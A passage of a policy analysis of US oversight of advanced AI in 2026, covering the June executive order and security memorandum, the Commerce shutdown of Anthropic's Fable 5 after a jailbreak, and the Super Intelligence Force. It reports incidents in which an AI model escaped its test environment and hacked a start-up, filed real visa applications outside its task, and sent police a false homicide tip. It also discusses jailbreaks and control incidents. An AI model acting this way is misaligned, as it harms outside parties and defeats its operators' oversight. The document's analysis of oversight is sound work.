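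That is a good reason to test models, but it doesn't address the point about nationalisation. The text of the original bill offers a better reply, since it calls only for options, and only if superintelligence seems likely. Neither side raised the Energy Department's conflict of interest. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and would be a natural home for a nationalised project, so it would be advising Congress on its own expansion. The Pentagon would have the same conflict under Harrigan's amendment.

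### Security or consumer protection

Romney and his co-sponsors deliberately kept their bill narrow. It dealt "exclusively" with extreme risks to national security, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. Blackburn's bill was broad, and critics at the Foundation for American Innovation attacked provisions unrelated to superintelligence, above all one declaring that training AI on copyrighted work is never "fair use". Because the testing programme is in the same bill, anyone who opposes the copyright provision has a reason to vote against both.

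The counterargument is that a broad bill attracts more supporters. The Future of Life Institute praised Blackburn's proposal for quickly winning support across the ideological spectrum, and her office's list of supporters includes parents' groups, film studios and the recording industry. Most of them presumably joined to protect children or copyright, so their support is weak evidence that they care about the testing programme, and they might accept a compromise that dropped it. But limiting a bill to security doesn't guarantee that it will pass either, since the narrow bill died without a vote.

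An office that also handled complaints about chatbots would probably spend most of its time on them, because the harms from chatbots are visible and the victims call their senators. If Congress wants an official to think about superintelligence, it should give that person few other duties.

### One office or many

Egan and colleagues argue that no single agency can manage every national security risk from AI. They would leave expertise in the existing agencies and connect it through CAISI and a White House working group. The group would meet regularly as well as in emergencies, like the one that has coordinated responses to major cyber attacks since 2016. This is meant to answer the usual objection to such arrangements, that agencies fail to share information, as happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the group would have two leaders, and only the president or the chief of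 staff could settle a disagreement between them.

The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that people argue over designs for grand institutions "without much discussion of how we get to those institutions". It proposes starting with a select committee on AGI. The same criticism applies to several of these drafts, which describe a finished office in detail but say much less about why cabinet secretaries would let it have any power.

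Harris and Harris have a different reason to avoid relying on one official. They want safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that "no single person or group" could use superintelligence unchecked. This objection is much weaker against an adviser who only coordinates and warns than against the head of a national project, because the adviser wouldn't hold that kind of power. If the government ever starts such a project, the person who runs it should not also advise the president on whether to stop it.

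## Which existing offices oversee advanced AI, and what the June 2026 orders gave them

A new superintelligence official would join at least a dozen federal offices that already do part of the job. President Trump divided much of the work among them in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department used a power that neither document mentions, and two of the world's most capable AI models became unavailable to everyone.

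### What the June documents ordered

The order mainly addresses the danger that AI will make it much easier to break into computer systems. The memorandum mostly covers the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use, and it replaces one that Joe Biden issued. The table lists the main tasks. The Congressional Research Service calculated the calendar dates for the order, and those for the memorandum follow from its limits of 90 and 120 days.

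| Due in 2026 | Document | Who leads | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Order | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' networks |
| 2 July | Order | Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the release of fixes |
| 2 July | Order | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects such flaws |
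| 1 August | Order | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA | Build secret tests of models' cyber abilities; design a voluntary scheme for early access to models |
| 3 September | Memorandum | Pentagon | Update the rules on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Memorandum | The president's science assistant, budget office | Plan how security agencies will get enough computing power |
| 3 October | Memorandum | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier AI from theft |
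| 3 October | Memorandum | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks |
| 3 October | Memorandum | Office of Personnel Management | Start a reserve of outside AI experts |
| No date | Memorandum | Director of National Intelligence | Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI |

The secret tests matter most for companies. The three lead agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official helps set the standard and then applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI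 developers. The administration finished the voluntary scheme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The strongest provision of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires security agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to switch off or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The provision gives the government leverage to make AI companies keep a model running, but a superintelligence official might need leverage to make them shut one down.

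The memorandum also requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. That rule does not cover a model that a company uses only on its own premises. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its published text never uses the phrase again or assigns anyone the job. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may assign it.

### The offices that test models

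The Commerce Department's CAISI was the government's first specialist tester of frontier models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. CAISI also assesses foreign models, such as China's DeepSeek V4.

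CAISI got very little from the June documents. The order only has the lead agencies consult CAISI's parent body, NIST, and the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department. This surprised some observers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the testing rather than an intelligence agency.

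The centre was already small, and its position has become more uncertain. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

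The NSA gained most of what CAISI might have expected. It has some of the government's best technical cybersecurity staff, and its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. But the NSA's task under the order covers only models' cyber abilities. Neither document calls for testing whether a commercial model deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

### The White House offices

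Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has the broadest role on paper. His office reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. Agencies must consult him on almost every task in it, and must go through him to consult the White House chief of staff. But his office has only a few dozen people, and some of its AI staff had left in the weeks around the order, according to Horizon.

OSTP mostly reviews what others write. Its director, Michael Kratsios, leads the computing plan jointly with the budget office and comments on the secret tests. Agencies must notify him within 30 days when they exempt a company from the contract rule. The national security adviser receives the same notices and reviews the joint strategy on AI risks. The order gives him only one role, as someone CISA consults about its directives. The budget office also searches for grant money and works with an interagency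 committee to write a policy on how agencies may use AI in classified and military systems.

Officials' formal tasks are a poor guide to their influence on AI policy. Vice President JD Vance has none, yet in April he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI companies about security. David Sacks reportedly delayed an earlier version of the order after he had stepped down as AI czar.

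### The departments

The Treasury's new role was the least expected. It had almost no part in AI policy until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks that day, because a model so good at finding software flaws could threaten the whole financial system. The order then gave his department the clearinghouse and a share in the testing. It is less clear who in the department can do this work. Horizon lists three likely offices, one of which mainly helps the Treasury use AI itself.

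CISA has more direct responsibility for defending networks, but when Horizon wrote, the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The order gives the Energy Department no task, but the memorandum gives it several. Its laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and its three nuclear weapons laboratories have extensive expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. If CAISI shrinks further, some of its testing could plausibly move there. Kratsios suggested something similar in 2025.

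The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but neither document names it. The congressional proposal to put it in charge of preparing for AGI would give it quite a different job. The State Department's one assignment is a strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with allies. Its new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which is under the arms control official, is a natural place for that work.

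Federal agencies also have chief AI officers, who mostly help their own agencies use the technology. The Treasury's chief AI officer, Paras Malik, is a partial exception, because he also advises Bessent and his office has brought banks, technology firms and regulators together to discuss AI risks. The June documents give the chief AI officers no tasks as a group.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests.

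Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government learned of it almost by accident. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

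On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, but this didn't persuade the officials. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

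Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Lutnick signed the letter because his department runs export controls, but Bessent had received the complaint and been leading the response to Mythos.

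The two sides still describe that day differently. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. IAPP, summarising Politico's report, quotes the administration's view that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. Officials may have had another motive, as they also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026).

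### The power Commerce used

Export rules let the Commerce Department send a company a private letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

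A model used over the internet never leaves the company's servers, so Commerce had to treat access itself as an export. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as releasing the technology, and points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners from all countries.

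In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to defend the legal basis. He argued that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology, but that a ban on all foreign access would still need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought that existing law didn't go that far.

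Lutnick's letter came ten days after Order 14409. Under that order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Lutnick technically complied by relying on a different law, but the effect on Anthropic was much the same as that of a licensing system with no published standards or hearing.

### How it ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 100 cyber security experts had called on the government to reverse the decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). On 23 June, Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos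 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

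Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports the company's own tests. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried, including one of its smallest, could do the same. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting the evidence this way. But if its summary of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed other officials.

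Part of the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Bessent and Lutnick may have asked those testers for their views on 12 June, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that their views affected the decision. A warning from the head of one company was enough to get another company's product shut down within about a day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks this comes close to the usual definition of capture, in which private firms steer public decisions.

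The officials had some excuse. The tests and the voluntary scheme in Order 14409 were not due for another seven weeks, so they had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. They also had no milder remedy ready, such as an order to fix one flaw by a certain date. If Amazon had found something truly dangerous, acting quickly would have been right, and the same improvised process might now look like good judgement.

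### Who holds each task

It is useful to check the existing offices against the seven duties that earlier proposals gave a superintelligence official. The table's third column gives the legal basis for the work.

| Duty | Who does it now | Legal basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Director of National Intelligence, for foreign AI; the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | NSPM-11; the 2026 defence act | Forecasts for the whole government of what American companies will build |
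| Testing | NSA for cyber abilities; CAISI for cyber and biological risks | Order 14409; voluntary agreements | A duty on companies to take part; tests for loss of human control |
| Incident response | CISA for civilian networks; the Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws; the FBI for hacking | Cyber security and criminal law; Order 14409 | Someone in charge when an AI system itself escapes or misbehaves |
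| Lab security | Pentagon, NSA, Energy Department and Director of National Intelligence, with willing companies | NSPM-11 | Binding standards and inspections |
| Watching rivals | Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence agencies | Intelligence law; NSPM-11 | None obvious |
| International talks | State Department, with allies | Its general powers; NSPM-11 | Anyone told to negotiate with China about advanced AI |
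| Slowing or stopping | Commerce Department, through export controls | Export law, on a disputed reading | A law written for the purpose, with a standard for using it |

Existing offices best cover the duty that needs no cooperation from American companies. The gap in incident response became visible in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a technology start-up. Export controls make little sense in such a case, because the danger doesn't come from foreigners using a product. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded that week with an AI Kill Switch Act.

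### A coordinator, or law and money

The events of June are decent evidence that the government lacked a coordinator. Amazon's warning reached the government through a chance remark and went to the Treasury because Bessent happened to be the most active official. Companies also have to deal with many offices at once. Anthropic says that in the ten weeks before the settlement it worked with the cyber director, OSTP, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several security agencies. The memorandum adds to this by giving some tasks three or four leaders, and it tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

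Which offices take the lead also depends heavily on the latest scare. In June, the offices that deal with cyber attacks and banks led because Mythos was good at hacking. Dean Ball, the former OSTP adviser, expects AI to cause a similar shock in biology soon. Horizon points out that different offices would then take the lead and would have to learn the same lessons about dealing with AI companies. An official who covered advanced AI as a whole could carry that experience from one crisis to the next.

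Senior officials did coordinate on 12 June. The Treasury, the cyber director and the Commerce Department were all involved in the calls to Anthropic, and they acted within a day. A czar would have had the same unclear evidence and the same blunt legal tool. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency instead, with its own emergency powers, enough money and protection from industry and politicians. Rozenshtein and Anthropic also want Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

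Someone would still have to write the standards. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped officials in June, but the companies drafting it would be grading their own products. A government tester would need money for enough skilled people to check the scores. CISA has lost staff and CAISI has no leader, and a coordinator could not fix either problem just by holding meetings.

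The lack of law and money therefore seems more important, at least for testing, lab security and stopping a model. Both take time, and Congress may never provide them. In the meantime, a president could assign one official, in writing, to receive every serious warning about a model and to get the government testers' opinion before anyone acts on it. Doing this in June would have required almost no resources and might have prevented much of the confusion. The opinion would be worth less, though, if the testers also reported to that official, and the request to CAISI's staff in November suggests that the White House is moving toward that arrangement.

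## The Super Intelligence Force: how it was created and what its charter says

Trump responded to the confusion of June by appointing a coordinator rather than through a law. On 4 October 2026 he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), in charge of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter covers some of the dangers of AI, which David Sacks's post as AI czar never clearly did. But the Force has no legal power over AI companies, and its charter doesn't include a duty to review new models.

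### The pledge of 19 September

Trump first promised an "AI czar" and an "AI force" on Truth Social on Saturday 19 September. He gave no details of either, Reuters reported, and much of the post was a promise to leave the industry alone. "We will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth", he wrote. He said the government would also be "looking for BAD", which it could do through the existing criminal and civil courts.

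Members of Congress were growing more worried about AI at the time. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, had said people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump had repeatedly played down such fears. He was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping the following Thursday, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to discuss AI security with China's vice premier on the Sunday.

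Three days before the post, Sacks had taken much the same position as Trump. He said developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and could be held liable for harm, and that new federal rules were unnecessary. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful, but it works poorly for the worst dangers of superintelligence, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns and a court usually acts only after the harm is done.

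### What the renaming order changed

Within days Trump had started calling the technology "super intelligence". He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made it sound fake. By 23 September Defense One had published an explanation of the new label, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

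On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording.

The order renamed AI “Super Intelligence” (SI) without changing which technologies federal law covers. It left the legal definition of AI in force. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that, for the order's purposes, SI includes everything the National AI Initiative Act already defines as AI.

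That could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress. He also had to consider whether it should amend or replace the existing definition. Either choice would require a lot of redrafting. The same section of the law, as printed on govinfo, defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence", and Wiley expects the change to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI standards and research.

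The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. The old definition applies until Congress passes a new one.

The September order applies only to the executive branch, although a day after the deadline the Russian state outlet Sputnik published an article titled *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Requiring companies or private citizens to use the term would need a separate legal basis and would probably conflict with the First Amendment.

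For anyone designing a superintelligence post, the definition matters more than the name. Limiting the definition to the most capable models would give the official a manageable subject. Kratsios could propose such a definition, but the order didn't require him to.

### An accord that binds nobody in law

Hours before he signed the order, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Some of them signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stanciuc lists six signatories: the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

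Microsoft and Amazon aren't on that list, even though Microsoft had already agreed to give the government early access to its models and Amazon's warning had set off the June crisis. Trump may not have asked every guest to sign, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a company refused.

Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, describes three main commitments:

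- each company will have internal controls for its frontier models, monitor them and fix problems;
- independent outsiders will assess those processes;
- the company's board will oversee risks, including those to cyber security and biosecurity.

The second commitment offers limited assurance, because an assessor who checks a company's processes can find that staff followed every procedure without establishing that the model is safe. Mills also doesn't name a system escaping human control among the risks, though a board could decide to cover it.

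Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It is not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could conceivably treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, which is already illegal. That would enforce a safety commitment only indirectly, and the FTC would first have to find out that the company had broken it.

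Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This approach has some merit. Six rival companies accepted the same commitments on one day, while Congress had tried for nearly two years to pass a testing law and failed. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it would hurt its business, for example when a rival is about to release a better model.

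### Clayton and the other members

Trump also said on 29 September that he was "very close" to naming his AI czar, according to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He named Clayton the following Sunday, again on social media.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. His confirmation hearing as DNI was on 15 July, so he had held that job for less than three months when Trump made him chair of the Force as well. He remains DNI.

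The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as joint head of the Force with Clayton, but *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Clayton as the leader and lists Ferguson with the others. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

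Whatever Trump's reasons for choosing Kupor and Clayton, their offices were already responsible for part of the work. Kupor's role matters because the government's shortage of AI specialists is one of its main weaknesses. In his June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, Trump had ordered Kupor's office to start a reserve of outside AI experts by 3 October, the day before he announced the Force. Clayton's office had until the same day to form partnerships with companies to protect frontier AI from theft, and to write a joint strategy on AI risks with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA).

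Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the firms that run critical infrastructure. Religious groups rarely feature in AI policy, and their inclusion suggests that Trump wanted the Force to calm public opinion as well as coordinate agencies.

### The arguments for and against a spy chief

DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is unusual work for an intelligence chief, whose legal authority wasn't designed for it.

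Clayton has some advantages over Sacks. He is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official, and he doesn't depend on a special status that lets him keep a job at an investment firm. He has a large staff and can see secret intelligence on foreign AI projects. He could also start at once, while a new Senate-confirmed post might have stayed empty for months.

Clayton will have to divide his attention between this role and a job that was already one of the most demanding in Washington. When Congress created the posts of drug control director and coordinator against weapons of mass destruction, it barred their holders from any other federal job. If a war or a terrorist attack coincides with an AI emergency, Clayton will have to leave one crisis largely to somebody else, and Ferguson, Michael and Kupor also have agencies or large programmes to run.

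An intelligence chief may also see AI mainly as a competition with foreign rivals. Trump's announcement encourages that view, since the first purpose he gave the Force was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. An accident at an American company isn't clearly part of either competition with China or ordinary intelligence work.

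### The charter's four tasks

The Force's charter has four main parts: reviewing risks, reporting incidents, building the capacity to respond, and preventing overregulation. The Force must report within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. That is one day after the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is due to report to Congress on advanced AI. Michael is well placed to make sure the two groups share their work.

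**Reviewing risks** could be the most valuable part for superintelligence. The Force could look beyond the June order and memorandum to the whole subject, including the chance that a system deceives its operators or helps build a more capable successor. Its weakness is limited access to information about American companies. Clayton can learn a good deal about Chinese laboratories through the agencies he leads, but he mostly has to ask American companies what they are training.

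**Incident reporting** would fill a gap that became obvious in June, when Amazon's warning reached the government by chance. A single place to send such warnings would be an easy improvement, but a presidential task force can't require companies to use it, and companies have the most reason to stay silent about the incidents that would embarrass them most. The Force would also need the government's own testers to judge whether a report was serious.

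A plan to **build response capacity** would have to decide who takes charge when an AI system itself is the problem. No office had clear responsibility when an OpenAI model escaped in July. The Force could assign roles in advance and run exercises. It would still depend on short-staffed agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and only Congress can give them more money.

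The task of preventing overregulation is in tension with the other three. If Clayton's review found that companies should slow down, he would have to recommend a slowdown while leading a body that exists partly to stop the government from restricting them. He might still do so, but his opponents could easily cite the charter against him.

The clause also has reasonable uses. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, a coordinator told to prevent excessive rules would have had grounds to object, or at least to ask what the testers thought. Companies that deal with a dozen offices would also benefit if someone removed conflicting demands. The duty itself is less of a problem than giving it to the same people who are supposed to warn of dangers.

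### No review of new models

The charter doesn't assign the Force to review new models before companies release them. The Romney bill of 2024 would have given an official that job, and Order 14409 gave three agencies a voluntary version limited to cyber abilities.

Nobody has told the existing testers to look for loss of human control, and the charter doesn't fix that. The Force could write a good general report on the danger without learning whether a particular new model posed it. There is still a case for leaving testing to specialists, because a committee of senior officials can't test a model and a second review might only delay companies.

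The table compares the charter with the seven duties that earlier bills and papers gave a superintelligence official. The last column lists what members can contribute through their other jobs.

| Duty | In the Force's charter | What members bring from their other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Partly, through the risk review | Clayton's intelligence on foreign AI |
| Testing | No | The Treasury's share in the cyber tests |
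| Incident response | Yes: incident reports and response capacity | The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Lab security | No separate task | Partnerships with willing companies, through Clayton and the Pentagon |
| Watching rivals | No separate task | The intelligence agencies |
| International talks | No | Bessent's contacts with China |
| Slowing or stopping | No; one task is to prevent overregulation | The FTC's power to sue companies that break consumer law |

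International talks seem likely to stay a low priority. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could hold back innovation. His position doesn't rule out direct talks with China, but the charter doesn't make the Force responsible for them.

### The five questions

The Force has little legal basis beyond Trump's decision, which he announced in a social media post. Congress took no part in creating it. Trump or any later president can close it as quickly as he created it, but can't fund it without Congress's approval.

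The Force reports directly to Trump and to his chief of staff, then Susie Wiles. She had already been settling disputes between departments over AI, so this made an informal arrangement official. It also meant that the Force reported to someone whose job was insecure, and Trump replaced her the next month.

The Force can't give orders to agencies or companies, and it can't review agencies' budgets as the drug control director can. Its influence comes from its members, who can use the powers of their own offices. If Clayton wants an investigation, for instance, he has to persuade Ferguson. If they disagree, only Trump or his chief of staff can settle it, as in the committees that Trump's earlier advisers had to work through.

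The Force has excellent access to information about foreign projects but poor access to information about American ones, where it depends on what companies choose to share. Six of these companies had just promised to monitor their models and let outsiders assess their controls. An obvious next step would be for them to send the results to the Force, because the assessors' findings and the boards' warnings won't help the government if they stay inside the companies.

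Clayton's accountability is harder to judge. The Senate confirmed him as DNI, and the intelligence committees can call him to testify in that role. But the AI post didn't exist when senators voted, so they didn't consider him for it. The committees also do much of their work in secret, which suits questions about Chinese laboratories better than questions about rules for American companies.

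## The Force's first two months and the rival plans, October to December 2026

The Super Intelligence Force spent much of its first two months on how AI companies should tell the government when a model does something dangerous. It held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and met again on 12 November. By the end of November it had issued a stern warning to companies but no rule. Meanwhile, Trump replaced the chief of staff to whom the Force reported, and outsiders proposed other ways to oversee advanced AI, ranging from industry self-regulation to a law that would let the government block training.

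### The first case and the first meeting

The Force's first case came from Anthropic. In October the company disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model had been told to work on a mock-up of a government form, but the mock-up would not load, so the model went to the department's public website and submitted the real form, in May and again in August. Hoefer writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

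The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. Its four leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), though the Force cannot impose penalties itself.

The members met a few days later, on 15 October, and formally adopted the charter, which started the 120 days they have to finish their work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That makes the deadline 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if the count had started from Trump's announcement. Democrats will have taken over the Senate by then, so any request for new laws will go to a different Congress. Gold, writing for the news site Semafor, sounded sceptical that the time would be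 enough, calling the window short and the questions "extremely thorny".

The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the outside panel that David Sacks stayed on to co-chair after leaving the post of AI czar. The report will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area is the closest the Force has come to addressing the dangers of superintelligence. But the panel's members have included the heads of Meta and Nvidia, who also signed the White House accord on AI safety in September. Unless they stand aside, they will be advising the government on how closely to monitor their own companies.

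Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took on the job of designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, was to run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. The Force promised to talk to frontier developers throughout its work, but it doesn't seem to have held a public hearing, asked for written comments or announced its own staff by early December.

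### What companies should report

On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced AI agents. The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby compromises the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

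This definition is much better than the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, which would cover almost any disobedient chatbot. It also separates two problems that officials treated as one in June. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable would not count, because a person was deliberately making the model misbehave, but the visa applications probably would. Michael's reporting system covers both kinds of event because the government needs to hear about both, even though the remedies differ.

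The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. After an incident, a developer should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. Hoefer argues that collecting such reports would show which safeguards keep failing and give testers real behaviour to look for. A superintelligence official could use them to judge whether loss of control was becoming more common, which is hard to tell from a few alarming cases.

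But a company can report only what it has noticed. In July another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. An order to report immediately would have saved at most a couple of weeks, since most of the delay came before Anthropic knew. The voluntary practices address late detection indirectly. They include keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, which help only if someone reads them.

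### Two months without a rule

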